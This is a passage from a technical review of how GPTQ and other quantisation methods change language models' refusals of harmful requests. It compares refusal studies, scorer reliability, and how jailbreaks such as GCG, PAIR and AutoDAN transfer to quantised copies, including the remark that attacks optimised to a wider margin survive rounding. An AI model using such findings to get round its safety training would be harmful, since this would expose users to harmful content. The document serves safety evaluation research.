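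with both sums running over the whole vocabulary. Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it lies between 0 and 1. KL divergence has no upper limit, and it grows quickly when the quantised model gives very little probability to a token that the original considered likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

In the following invented example, only two tokens are possible:

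| Case | Original | Quantised | TV | KL (nats) | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close call | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.010 | Yes |
| Clear lead | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.88 / 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.029 | No |

The same amount of probability moves in both cases, but only the close call flips, even though its KL divergence is smaller.

The relation between total variation and flips becomes more regular over many tokens. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals. GPTQ was one of nine kinds of alteration. Both versions were given the same text and predicted the next token at every position, so an early difference could not affect later ones. A flip here means the most likely token changed. The ratio of the flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95%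 of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.08 therefore means roughly 8% of the top tokens changed.

KL divergence is harder to interpret. A small error of size *ε* changes the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to *ε* but increases KL in proportion to *ε²*, so the share of top tokens that change (the flip rate) grows roughly with the square root of KL. The constant of proportionality varied about fourfold between combinations of model and text, so a KL of 0.1 nats could mean that 4% of top tokens changed in one combination and 18% in another. Felicio attributes most of this variation to averaging, because a few badly disturbed tokens can dominate a text's mean KL. When two copies came from different models and texts and their flip rates differed by at least 10%, the copy with more flips had the lower KL in 11% of cases and the lower total variation in 1%.

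Quantisation can change a model's next token without changing its answer to a question. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg et al., 2026) compared the next-token distributions of the original Teuken-7B and a 4-bit llama.cpp version at the end of each question. On a test of physical common sense, the total variation between them reached 0.56, but only 4.84% of answers flipped and accuracy fell from 68.9% to 68.7%. The answers depended on how the model ranked the listed options, and much of the probability moved among tokens that did not affect the ranking. Similarly, a quantised model can begin a refusal with a different word and still refuse.

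Perplexity, which Frantar and colleagues used to evaluate GPTQ, can miss changes for the same reason that accuracy can. Dutta and colleagues added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama-2-13B. Even with the strongest noise, perplexity stayed at 5.70, while the share of tokens the model would have predicted correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%.

### The amount of change and its direction

Neither divergence measure indicates whether the changes are for the better. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separated the two questions with a simple identity. If *V* of a benchmark's *N* answers flip, and a fraction *f* of those flips are improvements, then

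new score = old score + *V*(2*f* − 1)/*N*

If 60 of 1,000 answers flip, the score stays the same when half of the flips are improvements and falls by 1.2 points when 40% are. The identity also applies to refusal rates if *f* is the fraction of changes towards refusal.

Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 quantised versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, mostly GGUF files. Across all versions of each model, those with higher KL divergence tended to have lower average benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Most of this relationship came from badly damaged versions. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlation was 0.00 for Qwen and a statistically insignificant −0.24 for Devstral. In these same versions, KL divergence still correlated with the number of flips, at 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral.

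Felicio reports a starker case from pruning, which removes weights instead of rounding them. Two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B had the same KL on a set of maths problems and nearly the same flip rate, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. A low KL for a GPTQ model is therefore a reason to expect few refusal decisions to change, but it doesn't show whether those changes are towards refusing or complying.

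### Lower confidence in GPTQ models

Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, tested 4-bit GPTQ with the usual group size and calibration text. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, they measured the average probability given to the correct option. GPTQ lowered it from 56.83% to 53.69% for LLaMA-7B, from 61.14% to 59.73% for Mistral-7B, and by smaller but still significant amounts for BLOOM and OPT. The models' confidence in whichever option they chose stayed around 96%.

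The largest changes came on questions where the original model had been least confident. Rounding errors of the same size on every question could produce this pattern. With two options, lowering one option's score by 0.4 reduces its probability from 50% to 40%, but only from 95% to 93%.

Later work found a milder effect. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that 4-bit models were usually slightly less confident than the original models, with larger drops in confidence for certain combinations of model and task.

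### The decision-margin account

The decision margin *m* is how much higher a model scores its preferred response than the alternative before quantisation. For a refusal, it is the gap in first-token scores described earlier. If rounding adds an error *e* to this margin, the response flips when *e* < −*m*.

Suppose that across many prompts the error follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance of a flip then depends only on the margin:

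| Margin, in standard deviations of the error | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0 | 50% |

The real distribution may not be normal, and its width depends on the model, the method and the kind of prompt. But the table shows how sharply flips can increase when precision falls. Removing one bit roughly doubles the spacing of the grid. If the error also doubles, a margin of 4 standard deviations becomes a margin of 2, and flips become about 700 times as common.

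Measurements on ordinary tasks fit this account. In a Llama-2-70B model quantised with bitsandbytes, another 4-bit method, Dutta and colleagues found that answers with small leads changed most often. Felicio predicted flip rates from how many tokens had leads near zero and how much those leads typically shifted. The median observed rate was within 9% of the prediction for each of the five kinds of text.

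Felicio also proves a limit that holds whatever the error's distribution. For the top token to change, the total variation at that position must be at least half the gap in probability between the top two tokens. If a refusal's first token has a probability of 90% and the runner-up has 5%, quantisation must move at least 42.5% of the probability to replace it as the top token.

On this account, a well-trained model should keep almost all of its firm refusals of harmful requests at 4 bits when there is no attack. So a test of blatantly harmful requests could show no change even if rounding had shifted the margins considerably.

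Jailbreaks lower refusal's lead over compliance, which brings many more prompts close to the boundary. An attack prompt that succeeds on the original model with compliance ahead by only 0.5 fails on the quantised copy 31% of the time, and one that fails on the original by the same margin has a 31% chance of succeeding on the copy. If 100 prompts lie at each margin, about 31 change outcome in each direction, so the overall success rate stays at 50%.

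If a researcher instead replays only the 100 prompts that worked on the original model, every flip turns a success into a failure. The success rate falls from 100% to 69%, although the quantised model is no harder to attack. An optimiser that stops as soon as its prompt works would tend to produce such narrow successes. If it continued until compliance led by 4, the prompt would almost always still work after rounding. A drop in the success of replayed attacks is therefore weak evidence of greater robustness unless the test also includes prompts that failed on the original model.

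A model can start to comply and then refuse, or the reverse, so its first token doesn't reliably show whether the full response complies. Felicio's measurements also don't capture how errors build up over a long response.

### Refusals that change in both directions

The clearest example of refusals changing in both directions comes from quantising the key-value cache. This cache stores two lists of numbers for each token, called a key and a value, so that the model's attention layers need not compute them again. It can take up a lot of memory when the text is long. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded the cache and left all weights in 16 bits, whereas GPTQ rounds the weights once and leaves the cache alone. Cache rounding depends on the values in each new prompt, so its error rates do not apply to GPTQ.

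Xu and colleagues gave each model 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, without any jailbreak, and always took the most likely next token to avoid random sampling. A judge model called WildGuard labelled each reply as a refusal or compliance. Their main measure, the conditional flip rate, is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance after quantisation.

With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's refusal rate moved only from 35.6% to 33.4%, but 20.2% of the prompts it had refused flipped. These percentages correspond to the following counts:

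| | Refused with 4-bit cache | Complied with 4-bit cache | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused originally | 91 | 23 | 114 |
| Complied originally | 16 | 190 | 206 |
| Total | 107 | 213 | 320 |

Although 39 responses changed, the net loss was only seven refusals. Some of these changes may be labelling errors, since WildGuard agreed with human labels on only 94% of a sample of 200 replies. With an 8-bit cache, which gives a rough baseline, only 6.1% of Mistral-7B's refusals flipped.

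On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, Mixtral-8x7B refused 72.7% of requests both before and after 4-bit cache quantisation. But it answered 10.6% of the requests it had originally refused, about 40 in all, and refused about 40 that it had originally answered. Gemma-2-9B changed far less, losing only one of its 233 HarmBench refusals at 4 bits. This could be due to wider margins between refusing and complying, or to a smaller quantisation error.

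### When the error leans one way

The assumption of zero-mean error may fail for harmful requests, because GPTQ's fixed error can push similar requests in the same direction. If it lowers the refusal's margin by 1 on average, refusals with a margin of 2 would flip 16% of the time instead of 2.3%. Attacks that succeed by a margin of 2 would stop working only 0.1% of the time.

On ordinary text, Felicio found almost no such bias. Among tokens with small leads, compression reduced the lead in a median of 50.4% of cases, and no method's result clearly differed from an even split. The test did not cover refusals. These are a much narrower group of responses and could share an error that averages out over general text.

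The results on confidence are harder to interpret. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) infers that the distortion is systematic because, in work by Liu and colleagues, a correction applied after quantisation repaired a model's confidence. But errors that average zero can also lower average confidence. With two options, a logit lead of 2 gives a probability of 88%. If quantisation raises that lead by 1 half the time and lowers it by 1 the other half, the probabilities are 95% and 73%, which average 84%.

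Some of the cache results rule out balanced errors of the kind in the margin table, because such errors flip at most half of any group of responses, however small the margins are. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 85.5% of its HarmBench refusals, but its perplexity also rose from 6.5 to about 45,000, so the cache had broken the model as a whole. With a 3-bit cache, LLaMA-3.1-8B lost 25 refusals but gained 61, which is 55% of the requests it had originally answered. Its perplexity rose much less, from 6.4 to 31, but it also refused more harmless requests, up from 7.6% to 30.4% on a test of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

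At 3 bits, Mistral-Small-24B stayed closest to its original performance, with perplexity rising from 10 to 12. It stopped refusing 5 requests and began refusing 52, which was 44% of those it had answered before. Errors equally likely to push the model towards refusing or answering could produce that figure only if it had been close to refusing nearly all the requests it answered, so a general shift towards refusal is more likely.

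## Refusal tests on harmful requests without an attack

Two studies from 2026 directly tested how often GPTQ models refuse harmful prompts, with very different results. Kadadekar found that refusal rates were 12 to 68 percentage points lower for GPTQ models than for their baselines. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) found changes of at most a few points in English, and larger ones in Korean and Arabic. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B. GPTQ lowered its refusal rate by about 19 points in Kadadekar's tests, but hardly lowered it in the other study's English tests.

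### Large falls in refusal

Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of model and format, based on six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights. Six of the combinations used GPTQ, five used AWQ, and the other 40 were GGUF files, including the baselines. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a longer account of the same experiments, gives the rates behind most of the changes. Every model always picked its most likely next token and wrote at most 256 tokens. A phrase matcher with about 15 patterns then counted the refusals:

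| Model | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, GPTQ | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 93.6% | 25.5% | −68.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.1% | 36.4% | −47.73 |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 58.6% | 3.2% | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.4% | 55.5% | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 11.4% | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2% | about 74% | about −19 |

The baseline is a 16-bit model for the first four rows and an 8-bit GGUF file for the two 7B models.

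Each rate appears to cover 220 prompts, 100 of them plain requests from AdvBench and 120 jailbreak prompts, so the table does not only measure refusals without an attack. However, the technical report's analysis of refusal wording gives drops in whole percentage points, which is consistent with using only the 100 AdvBench requests. The drops were 59 points for Llama-3.2-1B, 52 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 90 for Phi-2, so the GPTQ copies of these three models also refused far fewer plain requests.

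GGUF copies of similar size refused much more often than the GPTQ copies. In the common Q4_K_M format, which uses about 4.85 bits per weight, Llama-3.2-1B still refused 90.5% of the prompts. It refused 80.0% in Q3_K_S, which uses about 3.5 bits. For all four models below 7 billion weights, the Q3_K_S copy refused at least 39 percentage points more often than the GPTQ copy, even though it was more heavily compressed.

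Kadadekar mainly wanted to know whether a developer could skip safety tests if a quantised model still did well on ordinary tasks. One quality measure, BERTScore, compares the meaning of a model's answer with that of a reference answer. With GPTQ it rose by 8.49 points for Llama-3.2-1B and 3.21 for Phi-2, stayed level for Llama-3.2-3B and fell by 0.26 for Mistral-7B. Kadadekar calls such cases "hidden danger", meaning that quality drops by no more than 2 points while refusals drop by at least 10. Four of the six GPTQ models, three of the five AWQ models and two of the GGUF files met this definition.

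The other two GPTQ models would have looked suspicious in a quality test. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 13 points of BERTScore. Qwen2.5-7B is not even in a looser category that allows a 5-point drop in quality, which implies that it lost more than 5 points.

Quality also did not predict safety in a consistent direction. Kadadekar paired quality measures with safety measures, 36 pairs in all, and calculated each pair's correlation across the formats of each model. Every pair had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. A developer who saw safety fall with quality in one model could therefore be wrong to expect the same in another.

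### Phrase matching and judge labels

The size of these losses depends heavily on the scorer. Besides the phrase matcher, Kadadekar used Gemma 3 12B as a judge to label each reply. Banterhearts lists the judge's refusal rates for the four smaller models:

| Model | Baseline | GGUF Q4_K_M | GPTQ | Change with GPTQ, judge | Change with GPTQ, phrase matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0% | 99.5% | 55.7% | −44.3 | −68.2 |
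| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91.8% | 90.5% | 62.3% | −29.5 | −47.7 |
| Phi-2 | 70.0% | 72.7% | 41.9% | −28.1 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 78.2% | −21.8 | −20.9 |

The judge found smaller losses in three of the four models, but they are still large, and the Q4_K_M copies barely changed.

A change in wording can account for part of the gap. Llama-3.2-1B usually began its refusals with "I can't assist with", whereas its GPTQ copy most often began with "I can't fulfill that". A matcher that searches only for the first phrase misses refusals that use the second. The two scorers disagreed on 102 of 400 replies that the GPTQ models gave to plain AdvBench requests.

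Phrase matching found refusals in 23.6% of the 8-bit Mistral-7B's replies, while the judge found them in 91.3%, so the matcher missed about three-quarters of them. The 12.27-point drop for Mistral's GPTQ copy was measured with this matcher, so it is weak evidence of how often that copy refuses. Kadadekar's largest gap between the scorers, 65.45 points, is for Mistral-7B's Q4_K_M file. Among the GPTQ models with published rates from both scorers, the largest gap is 38.8 points, for Phi-2.

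The largest change in judge-scored refusals for any GPTQ model is 51.36 points in Kadadekar and 44.3 points in the technical report's table. The difference may come from how they count partial refusals. The technical report mentions "partial refusal" as a label, while the paper describes only a choice between refusal and compliance. If 31 of the 220 replies from the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B were partial refusals, the drop would be 44.3 points if each counted as half a refusal and 51.4 points if each counted as compliance.

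The second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with Gemma on 91.1% of the AdvBench replies, and none of the hidden-danger cases changed category under its labels. When they disagreed, Claude was usually stricter. It counted 371 replies that Gemma had called partial refusals as compliance. Most of these gave harmful content with a disclaimer. Both judges are language models, and nobody compared their labels with human labels for these outputs.

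### The checkpoints and the software that ran them

Kadadekar made the GPTQ copies with AutoGPTQ, a widely used program, at 4 bits with groups of 128 weights and default settings. This is the usual setup, so the settings alone do not explain such large losses.

A bigger problem is that the models did not all run in the same software. The GGUF files, including the 16-bit and 8-bit baselines, ran in Ollama, while the GPTQ and AWQ copies ran in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Each change in the tables above therefore combines the effect of 4-bit rounding with any effect of switching software. In the study by Pape and colleagues, changing only the inference engine moved jailbreak success by 8.9 points.

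The effect could be much larger if the software also changed the model's input. Ollama normally wraps a prompt in the model's chat format, which marks the user's and the model's turns. Transformers does this only if the person running the test requests it. Banterhearts used the same prompt templates for both, but the chat format around them may still have differed. Without that format, a chat model may treat a request as text to continue and refuse less often.

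Two of the results suggest that something besides rounding changed. The first is an improbable rise in ROUGE-L, a quality score that measures how closely the wording of an answer follows a reference. For Llama-3.2-1B, it rose by 27.3 points with GPTQ and 25.8 with AWQ. Banterhearts attributes such gains to the longer, more coherent answers that these models gave to harmful requests. But Kadadekar's quality tests were ordinary tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code, so compliance with harmful requests could not have raised the score. Rounding normally leaves scores on such tasks unchanged or lowers them.

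The other clue is how Phi-2 opened its replies. Among refusals, the baseline's most common opening was "I'm sorry, but as", and the GPTQ copy's was "answer 1 research and identify" (with punctuation removed). The GPTQ copy's opening looks like a continuation of a bare question, although severe damage to the model might also produce it.

Software cannot explain all of the drop in refusals, because the AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in the same library and did not always agree. The AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59.5% of the prompts and the GPTQ copy 36.4%, or 75.5% and 62.3% according to the judge. This difference of 13 to 23 points most likely comes from the quantisation itself. For Llama-3.2-3B, the two copies were within 2 points of each other and both were more than 20 points below the baseline, which is consistent with either the software or 4-bit rounding in general causing most of the drop.

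Running the 16-bit originals in Transformers on the same prompts would separate the effect of GPTQ rounding from that of the software. Kadadekar loaded the originals in Transformers to take measurements inside the models, but calculated the refusal changes from the Ollama baselines. Until someone runs that test, the figures are weaker evidence that GPTQ rounding removed the refusals than that these particular GPTQ set-ups refused less. The comparison with GGUF has the same problem, because the GGUF copies ran in the same software as their baselines and the GPTQ copies did not.

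### A screening index based on refusal wording

Kadadekar noticed that models which refused less also refused in more varied ways, and turned this into the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI). It uses four features of a model's refusals:

- the share that begin with the most common opening
- the share whose opening occurs only once
- the entropy of the openings, which measures how varied they are
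- the average length in tokens

For each feature, the index takes the size of the change from the baseline and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. The score is then

RTSI = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + *w*₃*φ*₃ + *w*₄*φ*₄

where *φ* is the rescaled change, and each weight *w* is proportional to how strongly that feature correlated with lost refusals. In the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the most common opening lost 33.5 points of its share, one-off openings gained 40.5, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. The model scored 0.43, just above the 0.40 at which Kadadekar's "high" band starts.

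The low-risk group, with scores below 0.10, contained 23 of the 45 quantised copies and none of the ten with a hidden or nearly hidden loss of refusals. All 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies scored 0.10 or higher. Kadadekar then recalculated the weights 45 times, leaving out a different copy each time, and the result held. With only ten such cases of lost refusals, however, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate extends down to 72%. Using the share of one-off openings alone identified nine of the ten.

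The index may not work as well on other set-ups, because Kadadekar chose the features and cutoffs on the same models that the results describe, and recommends recalibrating them for any new set-up. Switching software could also change how models word their refusals, and so raise the score of every AWQ and GPTQ copy regardless of rounding. To use the index, a developer has to send harmful requests to both versions of a model and collect the replies, which is most of the work of a refusal test.

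### Small changes in English

Al Hakim and colleagues tested GPTQ on three chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using the settings and calibration text of the original GPTQ paper. Their English tests used three sets of harmful requests, each with its own way of counting harmful replies:

| Model | Do-Not-Answer | HEx-PHI | MultiJail, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 5.4% → 8.3% | 9.3% → 8.7% | 6.9% → 6.1% |
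| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1% → 6.7% | 9.7% → 11.0% | 16.0% → 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.2% → 3.4% | 12.7% → 15.0% | 12.5% → 12.7% |

Each cell gives the share of requests that led to a harmful reply, first from the full-precision model and then from its GPTQ copy.

Do-Not-Answer contains 939 instructions that a model should decline, and a small trained classifier labelled the replies. The only sizeable change was in Gemma, whose rate rose by 2.9 points. But two 8-bit methods, whose rounding errors should be much smaller, raised it by 2.2 and 2.3 points, so 4-bit rounding is probably not the main cause. The full-precision run may have come out low or differed in some other way.

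The HEx-PHI test was harsh because it judged each model by its worst reply to each request. Al Hakim and colleagues generated replies to 300 requests under 49 sampling settings, which controlled how freely the software chose among likely tokens. A scorer picked the worst reply to each request, and another model decided whether it was harmful. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, about 39% of the requests would produce at least one harmful reply. The measured rates were between 9% and 15%, so the models must have refused most requests very consistently, both before and after quantisation. With GPTQ, Gemma had two fewer harmful results, Llama had four more and Qwen had seven more.

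A judge model labelled each reply to MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in several languages, as safe, unsafe or invalid. Llama's 3.2-point rise in English is no larger than the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of about 3 points.

Llama's accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, fell from 76.5% to 34.7% with GPTQ. But the same quantised model lost only 2.2 points on another English multiple-choice test, and its answers to general instructions beat other models' output in 65.8% of comparisons, down from 66.8%. Al Hakim and colleagues chose each SafetyBench answer by comparing the probabilities of the options, so GPTQ could have lowered the score by disturbing how the model ranks options in that format, without making its written answers worse. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether the model refuses harmful requests.

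### Larger changes in Korean and Arabic

When the MultiJail requests were in Korean or Arabic, all three GPTQ models gave fewer safe replies:

| Model and language | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9% → 43.9% | 40.8% → 46.6% | 7.6% → 9.1% |
| Gemma-7B, Arabic | 57.1% → 55.8% | 30.3% → 28.9% | 12.4% → 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2% → 6.9% | 26.3% → 20.5% | 58.1% → 72.2% |
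| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9% → 15.3% | 21.4% → 15.2% | 46.0% → 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3% → 74.5% | 10.5% → 13.7% | 7.9% → 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4% → 72.3% | 11.3% → 14.4% | 7.2% → 13.2% |

An "invalid" reply is unnatural or unrelated to the request. Qwen's results are the easiest to interpret because the unquantised model usually gave a sensible, safe reply. GPTQ lowered its share of safe replies by 6.8 percentage points in Korean and 9.1 in Arabic. An increase in unsafe replies accounts for about half of the Korean drop and a third of the Arabic drop, and an increase in invalid replies accounts for most of the rest.

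This pattern fits the way GPTQ uses calibration text. The sample in the original GPTQ paper consists of mostly English web pages, so it provides little information about which errors matter for Korean prompts. AWQ reduced Qwen's share of safe replies by only 1.1 points in Korean and 3.8 in Arabic, and the 8-bit methods changed it by no more than 2.2 points in either language.

Weaker training in these languages could also produce the pattern. If a model was trained on fewer refusals in Korean, its Korean refusals probably have smaller decision margins, so the same rounding error would overturn more of them. Calibrating GPTQ on Korean text would help distinguish the two explanations, because most of the loss should disappear if the calibration text caused it.

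### Incoherent replies

A damaged model can look safer if only the attack success rate is reported, as the Llama rows in the table show. With GPTQ, Llama's share of nonsense replies rose by 14 points in Korean and 23 in Arabic. Its unsafe replies fell by 5.8 and 6.1 points, but its safe replies fell even more.

Leaving out the invalid replies reverses the result. Among replies that made sense, the unsafe share rose from 63% to 75% in Korean and from 40% to 50% in Arabic. This comparison also has a weakness, because the requests that still got a sensible reply after quantisation may differ from those that no longer did.

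Other scorers make the opposite mistake and count nonsense as compliance. The clearest case in Al Hakim and colleagues' results is Gemma-7B, which broke completely under SmoothQuant, a method that rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits. The Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI classifiers rated 100% of its replies harmful. In English MultiJail, where the judge could choose "invalid", it gave 99.8% of the replies that label and rated none unsafe. Al Hakim and colleagues rightly left this quantised model out of their overall comparison.

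Kadadekar's results show both errors. At about 2.5 bits, the GGUF copy of Llama-3.2-1B refused 36.8% of the prompts according to the phrase matcher and 97.7% according to the judge. The matcher tends to count garbled text as compliance, while a judge may count it as a refusal because it contains no usable harmful content. Phi-2's judge-scored refusal rate rose as its GGUF copies became smaller, from 70.0% at 16 bits to 79.1% at about 2.5 bits. Banterhearts suggests that the judge counted garbled replies as refusals.

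Phi-2's GPTQ copy is hard to assess because the judge counted 41.9% of its replies as refusals and the matcher only 3.2%. Some of the replies that only the judge counted may be refusals in wording the matcher doesn't recognise, and others may neither refuse nor help. A third label, like the one in MultiJail, would have separated the two.

### Studies of other 4-bit methods

Research on other methods also gives mixed results. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods...* (Kharinaev and colleagues, 2025), which did not test GPTQ, used both human raters and automatic scoring. According to a summary by Al Hakim and colleagues, it found that post-training quantisation could weaken the effects of safety training, and that the choice of method mattered more for small models than for large ones.

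*Q-resafe*, which also left out GPTQ, tested an AWQ model under a sampling attack, which leaves the prompt alone and changes how the software draws tokens. The AWQ model gave harmful replies to 42.4% of requests, compared with 29.8% for the full-precision original under the same attack, a considerable increase of 12.6 points. The paper also reports 0.3% for the original, but that was measured without the attack, so comparing it with the 42.4% would overstate the effect of AWQ. Al Hakim and colleagues, using their own sampling test, found a rise of at most 1.3 points for AWQ in English.

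Two papers from 2024 started much of this discussion. *Decoding Compressed Trust*, by Hong, Duan and colleagues, compared quantisation with pruning and found quantisation generally safer. Quantising Llama 2 models to 4 bits or more preserved fairness and sometimes improved it. *Beyond Perplexity*, by Xu, Gupta and colleagues, argued that perplexity is a poor guide to the safety of a compressed model. Kadadekar extends that argument to measures of answer quality.

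### Over-refusal, bias and truthfulness

Neither GPTQ study tested whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The closest evidence comes from a general instruction-following test, in which Al Hakim and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. GPTQ changed this rate by at most 1 point in all three models. Widespread refusal of ordinary requests would have lowered it much more.

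Phrase matching can also create the appearance of over-refusal. For Llama-3.2-3B, the matcher's refusal rate rose from 76.4% at 16 bits to 95.0% in the 3.5-bit GGUF file. The judge had classified every reply at both precisions as a refusal, so the increase was in how many refusals contained the matcher's phrases, not in how often the model refused.

The evidence on bias is conflicting, much like the evidence on refusals. Kadadekar used BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers. With GPTQ, the share of answers free of stereotypes fell by 5.6 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 18 to 21 points for the other three small models. Phi-2's fall was even larger when scored by the judge, from 60.4% to 22.7%. These comparisons have the same software problem as the refusal tests.

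Al Hakim and colleagues found almost no change in bias on a multilingual test of the same type, although GPTQ made some models more likely to guess. When a Spanish question gave too little information to answer, Llama-3.1-8B correctly said so 58.1% of the time with GPTQ, down from 68.1% without it, but its wrong guesses did not lean noticeably towards stereotypes. Their results are less clear for Jigsaw, which tests whether a model classifies toxic comments equally well across social groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama's score fell by 0.002 with GPTQ in the main results but by 0.121 in the appendix.

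Kadadekar's truthfulness test had only 50 questions per model. With GPTQ, the four smaller models' scores changed by between −7 and +10 points, but Banterhearts estimates that the test could reliably detect only changes of about 28 points or more.

### Why the results differ

Model size is the most obvious difference between the two studies, and it seems to matter in Kadadekar's results. By the judge's count, GPTQ lowered the refusal rate by 44.3 points at 1.2 billion weights, 29.5 at 1.5 billion, 28.1 at 2.8 billion and 21.8 at 3.2 billion. Frantar and colleagues also found that GPTQ raised perplexity most in small models. But a small model might be just as sensitive to a change in prompt format, so the trend does not show that rounding caused the drop in refusals.

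A model's safety before quantisation explains less. According to the judge, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B both refused every request at baseline, but quantisation lowered one model's refusal rate twice as much as the other's. Models that refuse every request can have very different decision margins.

Language cannot explain the disagreement, because Kadadekar tested only English, where Al Hakim and colleagues found the smaller changes. The scorer matters more and explains part of the losses in Kadadekar's phrase-matched results, but every GPTQ model in the technical report's table still fell by more than 20 points when scored by the judge.

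Qwen2.5-7B offers the best comparison between the two studies, because both quantised it with GPTQ at 4 bits. In English MultiJail, its share of safe replies went from 87.1% to 87.0%. In Kadadekar's test, its refusals, counted by phrase matching, fell by about 19 percentage points, or roughly 42 of 220 prompts. Model size and baseline safety are the same in both studies, so the remaining possible explanations for the different results are the prompts, the scorer, the software and the details of the checkpoint.

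Three factors could each have contributed to Kadadekar's result. More than half of the prompts were probably jailbreaks, which bring a model closer to the boundary between refusing and complying. The baseline ran in Ollama, while the GPTQ copy ran in Transformers. The phrase matcher is also unreliable for this model. For the 3.5-bit GGUF file, it recorded an 8.6-point fall in the refusal rate, while the judge recorded a rise from 99.8% to 100%.

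For a chat model of about 7 billion weights, the results of Al Hakim and colleagues are therefore the better estimate of how GPTQ affects refusal of plain harmful requests in English. They tested no smaller models, so there is still no comparison in which only the weights change for models of 1 to 3 billion weights, where Kadadekar found large drops in refusal.

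## Attack prompts written for the original model and replayed on the quantised one

HarmLevelBench is the main source of the idea that GPTQ weakens jailbreaks. Belkhiter and colleagues developed attack prompts on Vicuna 13B v1.5, an open chat model from 2023, and replayed them on copies quantised with GPTQ and AWQ. In human evaluation, GCG prompts succeeded 92.9% of the time on the original and 48.2% on the GPTQ copy. The drop is too large to be sampling error, but its cause is uncertain because the study does not report rerunning the same prompts on the original model.

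### The 56 questions and seven attacks

HarmLevelBench has seven topics with eight questions each, ordered from least to most harmful. Several topics are built around an ambiguous word. For "kill", the questions range from ending a Python script to killing a president. Belkhiter and colleagues rate the four lower levels as legal and ethical, so half of the 56 questions should need no jailbreak. The scale fits some topics badly. It places making a basic explosive from household chemicals in the legal half, and shooting a firearm at a target in the worst category.

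Three of the attacks are manual. A simple query sends the question alone, "ignorance context" puts a misleading introduction before it, and "role-play context" adds an imaginary scene that another model wrote for that question. The other four are PAP, PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG.

Only PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG fitted their prompts to the original Vicuna, so only these three truly test transfer. Belkhiter and colleagues also attacked the AWQ copy directly, but they tested GPTQ only with transferred prompts. Their study, a poster at a 2024 NeurIPS workshop, does not report the bit width of the quantised copies or the sampling settings, and it wrongly calls AWQ quantisation-aware training.

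### Success by human count

The table converts the human-scored percentages to numbers of prompts and adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method:

| Attack | Original | GPTQ copy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple query | 19 of 56: 33.9% (23–47%) | 22 of 56: 39.3% (28–52%) |
| Ignorance context | 17 of 56: 30.4% (20–43%) | 17 of 56: 30.4% (20–43%) |
| Role-play context | 39 of 56: 69.6% (57–80%) | 35 of 56: 62.5% (49–74%) |
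| PAP | 135 of 168: 80.4% (68–89%) | 123 of 168: 73.2% (60–83%) |
| PAIR | 53 of 56: 94.6% (85–98%) | 36 of 56: 64.3% (51–76%) |
| AutoDAN | 56 of 56: 100% (94–100%) | 38 of 56: 67.9% (55–79%) |
| GCG | 52 of 56: 92.9% (83–97%) | 27 of 56: 48.2% (36–61%) |

The PAP result is an average over three persuasion techniques (168 prompts), but its intervals use a sample size of 56 because the techniques share the same questions. For ignorance context on the original model, the paper reports 30.6%, but the nearest possible figure is 30.4%.

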